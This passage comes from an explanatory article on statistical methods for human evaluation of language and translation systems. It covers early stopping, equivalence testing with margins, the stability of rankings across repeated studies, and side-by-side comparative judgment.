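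Researchers can also collect fewer judgments by stopping early, but only if they use a stricter cutoff. Testing three times at p < 0.05 would give a false positive about 11% of the time. Wei and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.0221 for each of three tests, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. They also stopped a comparison if p was above 0.5, because it was unlikely to find a difference. In their simulations, this design needed an average of 990 judgments to match the power of a fixed sample of 1,200. The reduction comes from abandoning comparisons where the difference is small, so stopping for this reason is not evidence that the systems are equal.

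### Testing for equivalence

If system A wins 52 of 100 judgments, the p-value is 0.69 and the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 42% to 62%. The result is consistent with equal systems and with a substantial preference for either system.

Wei and colleagues recount that in 2018, researchers claimed machine translation from Chinese to English had matched human translation, based on raters' scores that showed no significant difference. Other researchers then evaluated the translations in other ways and found significant differences.

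Showing equivalence requires a test in which the systems count as different until the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest departure from a 50% win rate that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true win rate lies outside the margin or on its edge. Two one-sided tests, one for each edge, use

$$z_1 = \frac{\hat W - (0.5 - \delta)}{SE} \qquad z_2 = \frac{(0.5 + \delta) - \hat W}{SE}$$

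where $\hat W$ is the observed win rate and $SE$ its standard error. Both must exceed 1.645, the one-sided 5% cutoff. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie inside the margin. The interval can be 90% instead of 95% because the true win rate cannot be beyond both edges at once, so only one of the two tests can give a false positive.

With 500 wins in 1,000 independent judgments, the standard error is 1.58 percentage points and the 90% confidence interval for the win rate is 47.4% to 52.6%. This result supports equivalence within 3 points of 50% ($z$ = 1.90, p = 0.03) but not within 2 points ($z$ = 1.26, p = 0.10).

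Even equal systems rarely split the votes exactly evenly, though. With 1,000 judgments and a 3-point margin, the test shows equivalence only if A wins between 497 and 503 times, which happens about 18% of the time when the systems are equal. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,400 judgments for a 3-point margin and 5,400 for a 2-point margin. Repeated votes need the same correction as before, because underestimating the standard error makes it too easy to claim equivalence.

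Two systems can be significantly different and equivalent at the same time. If A wins 5,200 of 10,000 judgments, its lead is significant ($z$ = 4), but the 90% interval for its win rate is 51.2% to 52.8%, which is within a 3-point margin of 50%. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four of 12 language models were significantly more accurate in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points. With a 10-point margin, all 12 models counted as equivalent in the two languages.

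An equivalence test can show that two systems are nearly equivalent, but not that their outputs are close on each prompt, so it can't show why raters disagree.

### Who chooses the margin

The choice of equivalence margin can determine whether two systems count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as math tutors, compared success rates across 15 pairs of conditions. Only three pairs were equivalent with a 5-point margin, but all 15 were with a 10-point margin.

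Researchers often base the equivalence margin on the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the typical disagreement between raters. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points, so readers can see how the margin affects the conclusion. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and notes that a common rule of half a standard deviation would have allowed 0.44. The 90% interval for the difference between two models ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so they passed the equivalence test, but they would have failed with a margin of 0.2.

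A margin based on spread has the odd consequence that noisier ratings justify a wider margin. It works especially badly for forced choices, where the standard deviation of a single vote is close to 50 points. A margin of half a standard deviation would then be about 25 points, so a system that won 74% of comparisons could count as equivalent to its rival. Even a margin of 0.2 standard deviations would allow a win rate of almost 60%.

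It is better to base the margin on the decision that the result will inform. A company might accept a 47% win rate from a model that costs half as much as its current one, but it has no reason to accept any loss if the prices are the same. Developers who want to show that a change did no harm have an incentive to choose a wide margin, so they should set it before collecting votes and explain why it is small enough.

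Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, wanted to show that their watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text, did not make the text worse. Raters made 6,000 comparisons in five languages and showed no significant preference. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin supported the claim of no perceptible difference. If the 6,000 votes were independent, the 90% interval would extend only about 1.1 points either side of the win rate, so a study this large could support a much tighter margin.

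The meaning of a margin also depends on whether it applies to the win rate or to the lead. A 3-point margin on the win rate allows 53% against 47%, a 6-point lead. Publishing the interval lets readers apply their own margin.

### What makes a ranking repeatable

Even a correct result often fails to repeat. A study with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing a real difference each time it is run. If there are three real differences, each tested independently with 80% power, the chance of detecting all three is only 51%.

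*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) examined which study designs give repeatable rankings. Thirteen professional translators marked errors in translations from English into German or Chinese, and a formula converted the type and severity of the errors into scores. Three translators judged each short passage, producing nearly 140,000 scores in total. The researchers then sampled from these data to simulate many smaller studies.

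Stable ranking probability is the chance that, when a study is repeated with the same design, every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study appears in the same order in the second. The differences in the second study need not be significant, but a single reversal counts as failure. If the first study found 20 significant differences and each had an independent 97% chance of keeping its direction, all 20 would do so only 54% of the time.

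A study that finds no significant differences passes automatically, so a very small study could look perfectly stable. The measure is useful only alongside the number of differences a design detects. The simulated studies also reused the same translators, so they cannot show how the ranking would change with different raters.

How translations were assigned to raters had the largest effect on stability. Having the same translator score every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for German, compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each translator the same number of outputs from every system also helped, but generally less. In a pairwise comparison, the same rater already sees both systems' outputs. Giving each rater an equal share of every pair of systems is probably still worthwhile in a study of many systems, because otherwise raters who like long answers might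 happen to judge most of one system's comparisons.

Dividing the work evenly among translators made the German rankings more stable and the Chinese rankings less stable. Riley and colleagues link this to an unusual pattern in agreement.

| Average rank correlation between two translators | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| On a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Over all the documents they shared | 0.69 | 0.85 |

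The Chinese translators agreed less than the German translators about individual documents but more about which systems were better overall. Some of their higher agreement about systems may come from the study design, because averaging over more documents removes more noise. Chinese translators with documents in common shared about 90 per pair, while German translators shared at most about 50. Riley and colleagues still recommend an even workload, along with training to reduce differences between raters.

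With a fixed budget, one rating per translation gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. The same holds for pairwise votes, because repeated votes on a prompt partly duplicate each other. Collecting one vote on each of 600 prompts, instead of three on each of 200, would cut the standard error from 2.2 points to 2.0 if kappa is 0.1, and from 2.9 to 2.0 if kappa is 0.5. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends more raters per item, but that advice is about larger budgets, not about how to divide a fixed one between raters and items. Some prompts still need several raters if the study will also measure agreement.

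The last design choice was whether to adjust for strict and lenient translators by subtracting each translator's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. This helped a little in well-designed studies and more when different people had rated different systems or a few people had done most of the rating. Forced choices don't need this adjustment, and subtracting each rater's average preference for A would remove the preference the study is meant to measure.

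Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well, so the recommendations may not suit crowd workers or other kinds of text.

### Does showing outputs side by side raise agreement?

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested this with professional translators. The same three people judged each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and just saying which of two was better, on a five-point scale. To calculate alpha, the researchers converted the error marks into a winner or a tie.

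| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Agreement was higher when the translators marked outputs side by side, but the increase was not significant, according to the paper's limitations section. The one-at-a-time marks also date from 2023 and the side-by-side marks from 2024, so the translators may have changed how they worked in between.

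Side-by-side display had a much clearer effect on each translator's consistency. When the same error appeared in both translations, translators working from Chinese marked the same words in both 26.8% of the time when they saw the translations one at a time, and 67.5% of the time when they saw them side by side. For translations into German, the figure rose from 45.1% to 78.7%. However, the translators still disagreed with one another about which translation was better.

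The three methods agreed on the order of nine of the ten pairs of systems, and the preference-only result for the tenth was not significant. Asking only for a preference cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Song, Riley and colleagues warn that the preference-only method may miss subtle differences because it produces many ties, but it found significant differences in eight of the ten pairs, compared with six for each kind of error marking. It may have separated more pairs because preferences include qualities that the error formula leaves out, such as how natural a translation sounds. If so, the extra differences are real but concern those qualities rather than the number and severity of errors.
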